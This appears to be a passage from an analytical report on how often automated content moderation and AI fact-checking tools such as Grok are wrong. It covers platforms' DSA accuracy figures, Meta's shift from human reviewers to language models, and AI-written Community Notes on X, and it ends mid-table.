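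Finally, the platform must have set the 3% budget beforehand, independently of complaints, and for this set of removals. If 3% was a long-run average or an aspiration, exceeding it once would not prove that the platform had missed its target. The DSA does not require platforms to declare a budget, so there is currently usually no target to compare the reversals with.

The numbers in the example are realistic. TikTok removed about 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated about 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstatements equal about 4.8% of the removals. Some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter, so this percentage is not a reliable minimum for TikTok's error rate.

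The same reasoning applies to misses. Suppose a platform removes one million posts and later removes another 140,000 that it had left up, after users reported them. Even if every removal was correct, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%, which is too low to meet a 95% target. This limit holds only if the million includes every violation that the platform removed by other means, which may be hard to establish when several systems and teams remove posts.

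The method can show that a platform missed its target, but not that it met it. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals cannot exceed 2% of removals, so the platform will stay under a 3% budget however bad its filter is. A platform can also stay under its budget by refusing appeals that it should grant.

An alarm that combines reversals with a sample audit can fail to show that a filter has become worse. For example, a platform might raise an alarm when reversals exceed the highest number of wrongful removals that is plausible given its audit. If the filter gets worse and a sound audit detects the decline, that number rises too, and the alarm does not go off. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such an alarm mainly tests whether the audit and the records are consistent.

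They have not tested any of this on a platform's data, and it is unknown whether reversals often exceed a reasonable budget in practice. The central argument is simple enough for anyone to check, so their affiliation with Meta matters little to it.

They contrast their minimum with Schwemer's 2024 proposal to estimate the share of wrongful decisions that users never appeal. The table shows both approaches, and a random sample, applied to the example of one million removals, assuming all 47,000 reversals are genuine.

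| Approach | Extra information needed | Conclusion about wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum from reversals | None about who complains | At least 47,000 |
| Estimate of unappealed errors | If half of wrongful removals lead to a reversal | About 94,000 |
| Estimate of unappealed errors | If a tenth lead to a reversal | About 470,000 |
| Random sample | People recheck 2,000 removals and find 200 wrongful | Roughly 87,000 to 113,000 |

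Schwemer's approach estimates the likely total of wrongful removals, which is more useful to a regulator than the minimum. But the estimate varies fivefold in the table, depending on a share that nobody can observe from complaints. The obvious way to find that share is to recheck a random sample of removals, but a platform that has done so can estimate its wrongful removals without complaints.

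## How often automated moderation is wrong

For the second half of 2025, large platforms reported that between one in 500 and one in seven of their automated removals in the European Union were mistakes. The reported share of violations that automation missed varied even more, from almost none to almost all. Trujillo and colleagues compared these figures.

The last column of the table, which the platforms did not report, shows the share of items that must have broken a rule if a platform calculated the other three figures from the same set of items.

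| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63% to 86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
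| YouTube | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1.1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

Facebook ranks first among the platforms on accuracy but second to last on recall. For every 100 posts its software removes, 96 break a rule and 4 do not, while the software misses another 89 violations, almost half of all violations. Snapchat ranks last on accuracy but reports that its software misses only 5% of violations.

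Reviewers still remove some of those violations after users report them. Zuckerberg's decision to make Meta's filters more cautious may also help explain Facebook's low recall, but it can't fully explain it. Instagram's recall is 73%, and Trujillo and colleagues note that the two services share guidelines, infrastructure and moderators. The difference may come from what people post on each.

X's precision is so high that it is somewhat suspect. If only one removal in 500 is wrong, the people who checked X's removals agreed with the software far more often than trained people usually agree with each other about abuse or hate speech. This could happen if nearly all the removals were obvious spam, or if the checkers tended to accept whatever the software had done.

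### Which posts the platforms measured

A reader can test whether a platform's three figures fit together without seeing any of its data. Call the accuracy A, the precision P, the recall R, and the share of items that break a rule b. The software correctly removes bR of all items and misses b(1 − R). Every correct removal comes with (1 − P)/P wrongful ones on average, so wrongful removals make up bR(1 − P)/P of all items. Misses and wrongful removals together are all the errors there are, which gives

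1 − A = b × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

and therefore

b = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

About 1.1% of YouTube's user content would break a rule, or roughly 10,800 items in a million. The software would catch 16 of those and wrongly remove two or three other items, which makes it about as accurate overall as removing nothing.

YouTube's software is unlikely to perform this badly. The company reported taking about 30 million actions on user content in the same six months, on its own initiative and under its own rules. If software made even a tenth of those decisions, rightly or wrongly, a recall of 0.15% would mean about 1.7 billion violations in half a year, nearly all of them missed. More likely, YouTube counted something unusual as a miss, or measured recall on a different set of items from the one its software acts on. Trujillo and colleagues say only that the contrast with the 99.96%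 for advertisements raises questions about how to interpret and compare the figures.

TikTok's figures are consistent with each other only if about 96% of the videos it measured broke a rule. TikTok removes about 0.4% of uploaded videos worldwide, so the set can't have been a representative sample of uploads. It may have consisted of videos that software or people had already restricted. That would be a reasonable way to measure precision, but 91.8% accuracy on such a set can't usefully be compared with Facebook's 100%, which seems to describe posts in general.

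Snapchat reported a recall of 95%, a precision of 94% and an accuracy of 84% for its software, but these figures cannot all describe the same set of decisions. If the software correctly removed 95 posts, a recall of 95% means it missed 5, and a precision of 94% means it wrongly removed about 6. That makes about 11 errors in 106 decisions, an accuracy of about 90%, and any posts it correctly left up would raise the accuracy further. Rounding is too small to explain the difference, so Snapchat must have used different sets of items or averaged separate figures, perhaps from different countries or kinds of content.

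The calculation can miss problems, since a platform's three figures might look compatible even if it measured precision on one sample and recall on another. But when the implied share of violations ranges from about 1% to 96%, the accuracy column is useless for comparing platforms. Precision is easier to compare because it concerns only the removals, though it still depends on each platform's rules and on who checked the removals.

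### Meta's mistakes worldwide

Meta also publishes worldwide figures that include removals by people. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of all removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. The same page gives the mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything users posted. This percentage is much smaller because it is a share of hundreds of billions of posts.

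Many people are affected either way. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or over 570,000 a day across the two platforms.

These global figures are worse than the 96% and 97% in Meta's European reports. Removals by people may be wrong more often than removals by software. If software were 96% precise everywhere and made half of Facebook's removals, the other half would have to be about 84% precise to bring the total down to 90%. But reviewers get the doubtful cases, so they would do worse even if they were better judges. Meta's software may also make more mistakes outside Europe, where it must handle many more languages. The published totals don't show which explanation is right.

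Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. If Meta measured both periods the same way, wrongful removals on Instagram fell from as many as 13 in every 100 removals to about 8. This would not prove that the software got better at telling violations from innocent posts, because Meta could have achieved the same result by removing fewer posts.

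Recall would help to tell the difference, but Meta does not give it in these global summaries. The nearest substitute is prevalence, an estimate of how much of what users see breaks the rules. Prevalence stayed about the same in most areas in the first half of 2026, which counts in Meta's favour. Meta also said it had reduced the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by using language models to close gaps in enforcement.

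That last claim is weaker than it looks, because Meta seems to have changed how it measures prevalence at about the same time as the thing it was measuring. In March, Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools would help measure prevalence and that the next reports would reflect the change. Changes in how people label the samples had affected the numbers before. Meta attributed apparent increases in nudity in late 2025 largely to better reviewer training and changed review procedures, which affected the labels.

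A quarterly average can also hide a short rise in errors. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called a very brief period. One tired reviewer can't make enough mistakes in a shift to double a global error count.

### Languages and dialects

Most of the platforms failed to give the accuracy figures that the DSA requires for each official EU language. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown, probably because most of its content is images. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, saying in one passage that it gave figures for 22 languages and in another that it reported by country.

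Snapchat explained that it generally does not track the language of its content, or cannot because of the type of content, so it used countries instead. Countries are a poor substitute because a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch and French, and one for Latvia mixes Latvian and Russian. If the software works well in the larger language and badly in the smaller one, the national figure will look fine.

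Even if platforms complied fully, their reports would leave out many users. The templates do not require figures for Arabic, Turkish or Ukrainian, which millions of people in the EU speak, because these are not official EU languages. They also do not require figures for dialects. Arabic speakers from Morocco and Iraq may use the same word quite differently, and software trained on one country's posts may treat an ordinary remark from the other as abuse. An overall figure for Arabic would not show these errors separately, even if every platform reported one.

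The evidence on particular languages comes mainly from individual cases. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes an Instagram post from Brazil with eight photographs showing symptoms of breast cancer, five of them with visible nipples. Meta's rules allowed such images for health education, and the post had the words "Breast Cancer" at the top in Portuguese, but a nudity classifier removed it.

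In response to one complaint, Meta then improved the software's ability to detect signs of a breast-cancer context, including text within images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send an additional 2,500 posts to human review that the software would previously have removed. The reviewers may still have removed some of them.

Software also misses violations because of language. The Board describes a Polish post with a picture of a curtain striped in the colours of the transgender flag and a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's systems did not recognise that the post encouraged suicide. Even with a translation, the software would have to connect the joke to the curtain and its colours.

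The Board therefore warned companies against judging new models by tests that use only English or give it too much weight. In particular, it doubted that a model trained mostly on machine-translated English would understand humour and cultural references in Amharic. Those doubts predate the models that Meta began deploying in 2026, so they are a good reason to demand figures for each language but not evidence of how the newer models perform.

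These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. The Board picks cases for their importance rather than at random, so two conspicuous mistakes, in Portuguese and Polish, don't show whether software does worse in those languages than in English. That comparison requires applying the same rule to a random sample in each language, with checkers who know the dialect. Meta has presumably done something close to this for the 24 official languages, since it reported figures for all of them.

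### YouTube's experiment of 2020

In the spring of 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers away from their offices, and the company let software remove more videos without waiting for human review. YouTube reported removing about 11.4 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Appeals also doubled, and about half of them succeeded, compared with one in four before.

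This looks like a natural experiment in taking people out of moderation. It suggests that wrongful removals went up, because a much higher proportion of appeals succeeded and there is no other obvious reason for that. But users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, so successful appeals amounted to at most about 1.5% of all removals. The number of wrongful removals among the rest is unknown.

YouTube also, in effect, lowered its thresholds for removing videos when it lost its reviewers. It had to choose between leaving up more harmful videos and removing more innocent ones, and it chose the second, especially for violent extremism and child safety. A lower threshold increases wrongful removals by itself, as in the example of the 10,000 posts, so the change was not purely a test of software against people.

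YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, which may have helped more of them succeed. It mostly did not give strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, so users had less reason to appeal. People were also uploading different things during lockdown. The episode is good evidence about what happened when a platform replaced absent reviewers with more aggressive software. It is much weaker evidence about how the same software would have performed with cautious settings, and almost no evidence about today's language models.

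### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta's more recent change is permanent and more ambitious. In December 2025, the company expected to move to language models "over the next few years", while people concentrated on the most sensitive and difficult areas. On 19 March 2026, it announced it was introducing the models into enforcement, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that it would cut back on contractors, who have come from companies such as Accenture.

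In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the requests that previously went to human reviewers, and that Meta wanted to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the takeover of the first half to 2025, while *Meta加速AI取代人工內容審查 藉年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, dates it to 2026, which fits better with Meta's own chronology.

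Meta justifies the replacement by saying that its newer systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans while finding 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces this statement, which the company gave to the Guardian. Meta had given the Financial Times the same figures in June, describing tests since March. If the figures hold up, the models make fewer errors of both kinds than people do, which no change of threshold could achieve.

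Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 removals, 900 of them correct. If the model makes 13% fewer wrongful removals and finds 10% more violations, it makes 87 wrongful removals and 990 correct ones. Precision rises from 90% to about 92%, which still leaves roughly one removal in twelve wrong. This calculation assumes that "mistakes" means wrongful removals, as the phrasing suggests. The result would be different if Meta also counted misses or wrong penalties.

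Little else is public about the test. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that accounts of it do not explain how Meta ran it, what counted as a mistake or which languages it covered, and that nobody independent has verified the result. The most useful missing figures are the sample size and the human reviewers' error rate. The significance of a 13% reduction depends on whether the reviewers were wrong in one case in fifty or one in five.

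It also matters who decided which answers were right. In its announcement of the change, Meta says that it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only when it consistently does better than current methods. Presumably, Meta treats the experts' decisions as correct and measures both the model and ordinary reviewers against them. If so, the result would mean that the model agrees with Meta's experts more often than a contractor does. That is useful to know, but a model that copied the experts' mistakes would have those mistakes counted as correct.

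According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the test cases came from the same process, the models might do better on them than on new slang or posts about a sudden conflict.

Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and, according to the Financial Times report, told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A test result applies only to the model and prompt that were tested. Meta gave the same figures of 13% and 10% in June and November, and in November it said they came from its latest tests, so it is unclear whether they apply to the model that now makes the decisions.

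The average also hides differences between policies. In March, Meta said that its AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. It also said that user complaints about impersonation of prominent people fell by 80%, and that the systems caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that none of its review teams had caught. If the 13% average includes the solicitation test, the models must do less well than 13% in other areas, and they may do worse than people in some. The tasks also differ greatly, from spotting a fake login page to deciding whether a slur is a quotation.

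A fall in total mistakes can also hide a rise in some languages. Meta says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before. That means the systems can process those languages, but quality may still vary between them. Suppose human reviewers make 900 mistakes in English and 100 in Amharic, and the model makes 720 and 150. Total mistakes fall by 13%, but mistakes in Amharic rise by 50%. These numbers are invented, but nothing Meta has published rules out such a pattern.

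Employees describe the change as much less successful. In June, an insider told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Others complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which the company denied. In November, employees told the Guardian that moderation had become a mess, run by "skeleton teams". These teams had lost between a third and two thirds of their staff, though accounts of the report differ on the figure. The employees said the systems misinterpreted context, particularly in languages other than English, and users had more trouble reaching anyone who could undo a mistake.

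These accounts are anonymous, come from people whose colleagues are losing their jobs, and include no error rate. But the employees can see cases that outsiders cannot, and their complaint about languages matches a weakness the Oversight Board had already identified. Their complaint about speed is also easy to believe, because Meta went from a plan for "the next few years" to half of all review requests within about six months.

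Meta and its employees could both be right. If a model makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but Meta uses it to make 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes stays about the same. If Meta uses it for even more decisions, the total rises, even though each decision is more reliable. According to Infobae, the employees argue that each failure reaches more users because AI works so much faster than a person. A model's mistakes are also likely to cluster, since every copy of it will make the same mistake on the same phrase.

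Outside monitors have counted more takedowns, though their figures should be read with caution. The digital-rights group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Infobae says that 514 of them were on Meta's platforms, while Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) attributes all 657 to Meta. The group had counted 210 on Meta's platforms in all of 2025. Even using the lower figure for 2026, the monthly rate on Meta's platforms rose almost fivefold.

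Such a rise could reflect more wrongful removals, or more people who know where to report them. The group records incidents that come to its attention, and Infobae notes that a recorded incident does not prove that the decision was wrong or that AI made it. Some of the removals also had other causes. Arab48 reports complaints that Instagram restricted accounts supporting President Lula shortly before the second round of Brazil's election. It also reports Meta's reply that most of its account removals in Brazil followed court orders or electoral rules. Meta would have had to comply with those orders even if a person or a perfect model had made the moderation decisions.

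Even employees may struggle to identify what caused a particular mistake. They told the Guardian that moderation combines language models with older filtering and ranking systems, and that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how posts are treated. If a harmless post disappears from view in November 2026, the cause might therefore be the new model, a ten-year-old classifier or a ranking change that nobody intended as moderation.

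Meta could settle much of this by publishing the test, as the Oversight Board's co-chairs asked it to do shortly after the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrible material, but wanted the company to share results for different cultures and conflict zones and to accept continuing independent review.

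A convincing comparison would give the model and working moderators the same posts, with the same surrounding conversation and the same version of the rules. People who had seen neither answer would then decide each case, with more than one person judging the difficult ones. The time moderators had for each post would also matter. Even if a model outperforms moderators who get fourteen seconds per post, as at Meta, a moderator who has two minutes and knows the dialect might still do better than the model.

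## How often automated fact-checking is wrong

When three professional fact-checkers rated the same 188 posts on X, they agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok, the chatbot built into X, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) takes these figures from a later version of *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), a study of people who ask chatbots to check posts. Grok did almost as well as a professional by this measure, but agreement rates don't show how reliable either is. The figures also cover only the verdict, and software can go wrong earlier by choosing the wrong claim or finding the wrong evidence.

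### Errors at each step

Some of the best figures on choosing which claims to check come from Community Notes, X's programme in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. Since September 2025, software can propose notes too. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the busiest of these programs, the Community Writer, which their employer SpaceXAI runs. It has a filter that predicts which posts will receive a note that raters approve. In June 2026, the largest stream of candidate posts included 73.4% of the posts that received an approved note from a human writer. The filter kept 17.1% of the stream, which included 55.8% of the posts with an approved human note. It therefore discarded more than four fifths of the stream, including about a quarter of the posts in it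 that received such a note. Some of these are considered again later, as more users ask for a note.

Software also checks posts that don't need checking. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own note-writing program on X for three months from November 2025. The program considered only posts that users had flagged. It skipped 29.0% of them because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. Among raters who found fault with its notes, an average of 36.6% still said the post needed no note, compared with 25.7% for human-written notes on the same posts.

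*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, gives examples of AI notes that were accurate but missed the point of the post. One correctly identified the origin of a meme character in a post meant as a joke. Another established that a public figure had been at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about the discussion there. A test that scored only factual accuracy would have counted both notes as successes.

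In October 2025, Grok told users that MSNBC's footage of a "No Kings" protest dated from 2017, citing a note that raters had not approved. An AI bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle had proposed the note, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI*, from a small debunking site, reports that the footage was from October 2025 and that the note offered no evidence for the earlier date. Grok gave the correct date two days later.

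Citing reputable sources reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a note can cite an excellent newspaper for something the newspaper never reported. Li and Bakker's program cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes far more often than human writers did. Its sources scored 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for the human writers' sources, but the rating service covered only 58% of the program's links and 38% of the human writers' links.

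*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes a test of 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model had to predict PolitiFact's rating of more than 6,000 claims, choosing among six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models struggled, but did better when given curated evidence. The test is hard partly because a model gets no credit for answering "Mostly True" when PolitiFact said "Half True". Still, the improvement suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the right evidence, and new posts don't come with curated evidence.

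Errors at the separate steps add up. If software has a 90% success rate at each of three steps (choosing the right claim, finding adequate evidence and reading it correctly), and the failures are independent, it gets all three right in only 73% of cases. A developer could still truthfully advertise 90% accuracy by citing the rate for a single step.

### Why benchmark scores overstate accuracy

PolitiFact publishes its verdicts online, and the claims in the Stanford test span 18 years, so many of the answers may have been in the models' training data. A model with web search could also find PolitiFact's article. A correct answer may therefore show only that the model can repeat a person's verdict. That is useful when an old rumour comes back, but it is little evidence of how well the model would judge a new claim. The models' poor results are more discouraging given this possible help. A fairer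 test would use only claims made after a model's training ended and exclude finished fact-checks from its search results.

The evidence available to check a claim also improves over time. By the time somebody builds a benchmark that includes a claim about a council's libraries, the council has published its accounts and reporters have counted the libraries. On the day of the post, the software may find only two politicians contradicting each other. This problem is much worse during wars. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the volume and reach of manipulated content were far greater in the conflict that began with the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 than in earlier conflicts. In the first hours of an attack, a careful checker should often answer that it does not know yet, but benchmarks that score every claim against a settled verdict give little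 credit for that answer.

Benchmarks also usually supply one sentence with a definite meaning, while a real post may be a joke, a cropped video or a screenshot with a sarcastic caption. Requests for fact-checks can be unclear too. Wack and Warren had a language model sort nearly 48,000 requests for Grok to check something, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question.

Professional fact-checkers also cover a different mix of true and false claims from the one users ask about. They mostly write about falsehoods, and Wack and Warren cite a count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles reached a verdict of "True" or "Mostly True". Among the posts that users asked Grok about in January and February 2026, Grok rated 51.4% true, excluding those on which it gave no clear verdict. A program that rated every claim "Half True" or worse would match PolitiFact on 89% of its articles.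 If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, the same program would misjudge about half of what people on X want checked.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

X users can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get a public answer within seconds. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that this was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X introduced the feature. Renault and colleagues collected about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok or Perplexity, a rival AI service with its own X account, from between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

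In the first version of the study, human fact-checkers rated a sample of 100 of these posts. Grok's ratings agreed with theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. The versions of Grok that developers can use directly did better, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. In the later version, with 188 posts, the gap between these two kinds of agreement was only 1.4 points for Grok-3. Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers had risen, but the fact-checkers' agreement with one another had fallen by more, almost five points.

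Grok can agree with professionals as often as they agree with each other and still not be interchangeable with them. For example, in a set of 100 posts, 60 might be clear and 40 borderline. Two professionals might agree on all the clear posts and none of the borderline ones, while a bot might agree with a professional on 50 of the clear posts and 10 of the borderline ones. Both agreement rates are 60%, but the bot has made ten plain mistakes that neither professional would have made. To find out whether Grok makes such mistakes, a researcher would have to compare it with the professionals only on the posts where the professionals agree.

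The two bots agreed with each other on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. The rest were milder differences, such as "false" against "partly false". Wack and Warren found much higher agreement when they had a Perplexity model recheck a sample of Grok's verdicts. It agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, but these figures leave out claims that Perplexity could not resolve and posts on which Grok gave a mixed answer (20% of the posts it answered). Two programs that search the same web can also agree because they found the same bad source.

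Users often can't check Grok's reasoning. Only 30.4% of its answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave only a verdict.

The worst examples come from breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how users turned to Grok in June 2025, when AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled war footage were circulating. Full Fact later tested ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini through their developer interfaces, and found chatbots repeating misinformation about wars, AI-generated images and royal quarrels. After Full Fact contacted Google, the same claims were reportedly "consistently debunked" on the Gemini website. The website may run a better version, or the answers may have changed in the meantime, and users cannot tell which version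 they are getting. Neither investigation gives an error rate for ordinary use, because both focused on claims that were likely to cause trouble.

### One verdict on many posts

Claim matching produces a different kind of error, in which software can apply a correct verdict to a post that doesn't endorse the claim. Suppose a fact-checker correctly rates "the city closed four of its ten libraries" as false, and software finds 5,000 posts containing the claim. Of these, 4,700 repeat it as true, 200 quote it to refute it, and 100 make fun of it. If the software labels all 5,000 posts as false, 6% of the labels are wrong, and most of the wrong labels penalize people for correcting the claim.

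This software would score perfectly on a test of whether two texts contain the same claim. To avoid the mistake, it also has to detect what the user is doing with the claim. TikTok gave Full Fact a strike for content that highlighted misinformation, which looks like this kind of mistake, though TikTok has not explained whether claim matching caused it.

Meta's policy of copying verdicts only to near-identical posts should prevent many of these errors, but not all, because somebody may repost a fake image unchanged and write "don't fall for this" above it. A stricter match would avoid that error but miss some posts that spread the image with a slightly different crop.

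Measured rates of this error are hard to find, although a platform could produce one with little work. It could take a random sample of posts that inherited a verdict from a fact-check and have people sort them into those that repeat the claim, quote it neutrally, mock it or refute it. With 2,000 posts, it could estimate a 6% error rate to within about one percentage point. High accuracy in the original fact-checks does not show that the thousands of labels software derives from them are accurate.

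### What wrong verdicts do to readers

The best-known experiment on this, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), tested a language model that is now old. Participants saw true and false political headlines. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some always saw the model's fact-check, some could choose to see it, and some saw fact-checks that people had written.

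The human-written checks made participants better at telling true headlines from false ones, both in what they believed and in what they would share. The language model's checks had no significant effect on average, even though the model was good at identifying false headlines. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less, and when it was unsure about a dubious headline, they could end up believing it more.

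A simple model shows why the average can hide so much. If a correct verdict improves a reader's accuracy by d and a wrong one reduces it by the same amount, then software that is right in a share a of cases changes accuracy on average by

d × (2a − 1)

If a wrong verdict harms a reader as much as a correct one helps, software that is 90% accurate gives readers 80% of the possible net benefit. At 75% accuracy they get half, and at 50% they get none, because half of them are better off and half are equally worse off. Real harms and benefits are unlikely to be equal, but a reader who trusts the software will still lose something each time it is wrong.

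Language models have improved a great deal since DeVerna and colleagues first posted their results in 2023, and later experiments are more favourable. Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, and found that these fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in comparable studies. When participants knew which model they were reading, their reactions to Grok, but not to Perplexity, split along party lines. In an experiment described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), 1,450 Republicans saw posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. The researchers concluded that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such posts.

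These results are encouraging if the verdicts are right. But persuasive verdicts do more harm when they are wrong, and people have less reason to doubt a source that is usually correct.

Wack and Warren cite a 2020 experiment in which labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. A platform that labels a fifth of its falsehoods may therefore make the rest seem somewhat more credible. Wack and Warren also cite survey experiments in which fact-checking made people more sceptical of both true and false information.

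### Professional fact-checkers and the end of Meta's US programme

Professional fact-checkers can use software to find claims, gather documents or draft an article, and still decide the verdict themselves. A bad search result then wastes the fact-checker's time but may not reach the public. However, eighty fact-checking organisations cannot check everything that billions of people post.

Meta's third-party programme extends that capacity by using software to copy each rating to other posts. In the United States, Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes in 2025. According to *Facebook Community Notes*, Meta publishes a note only when contributors who normally disagree with each other find it helpful, and the note then appears as a label at the bottom of the post. Community Notes relies on a large number of volunteers in place of a small number of paid specialists, whose "False" ratings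 also reduced a post's distribution.

The volunteers who write Community Notes still rely on professional fact-checkers. According to Miller and colleagues' summary, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that, in a large collection of notes on X, those on already documented falsehoods were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other kinds of source. AI writers rely on fact-checkers even more visibly. Snopes appeared in 3.9% of the notes by Li and Bakker's program and 0.7% of human notes, and R Street Institute lists AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact among the sources that AI notes typically cite. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, both the volunteers and the software will have less to cite.

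The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) mostly rejected the idea that community notes and AI note writers could simply replace them. They saw both as complements to their work that could widen coverage and bring new claims to light, but complained of uneven quality, possible bias and slow publication. Fact-checkers have an interest in not being replaced, but the citation figures support their view that community notes and AI note writers complement their work.

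### How a note gets shown on X

A note on X becomes public only if raters with different outlooks find it helpful. A simple majority is not enough. X's algorithm starts from each rater's history and treats every rating r as a sum:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and i_u is how generous the rater usually is. The rater's outlook is f_u, a number that the algorithm infers from past ratings and that in practice closely follows left and right in politics. The note's slant is f_n, and its helpfulness after allowing for who rated it is i_n. The note appears publicly if i_n is high enough.

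Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (f_u = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (f_u = +1) judge two notes. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. Let μ be 0.3, and assume all raters are equally generous, so i_u is zero.

| Note | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Helpful, all | Slant f_n | Helpfulness i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 80% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bridging | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.4 |

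The bridging note scores higher even though fewer raters liked it. The real calculation also pulls i_n towards zero. This affects notes with few ratings more, so late notes are at a disadvantage.

This rule makes showing a note a human decision in the strict sense, because people examine the note beforehand and can reject it. But the rule measures agreement, which is only a proxy for truth. An accurate note on abortion or a war may not be shown because one side dislikes it. Under X's rules, ordinary users also never see notes that confirm a post, however highly contributors rate them. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied.

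### AI writers and human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) set out the division of labour that X adopted: people and language models both write notes, and only people rate them. An AI writer first has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. After that, X limits its output according to its hit rate,

(approved − rejected) / (approved + rejected + undecided)

leaving out notes that too few people have seen. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Miller and colleagues' figures imply that the average human writer would manage about 1.4%. In February 2026, X added a mixed form called Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains.

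Two outside studies of quality seem to contradict each other.

| Study | AI notes | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, September 2025 to March 2026 | 31,464 from 24 accounts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
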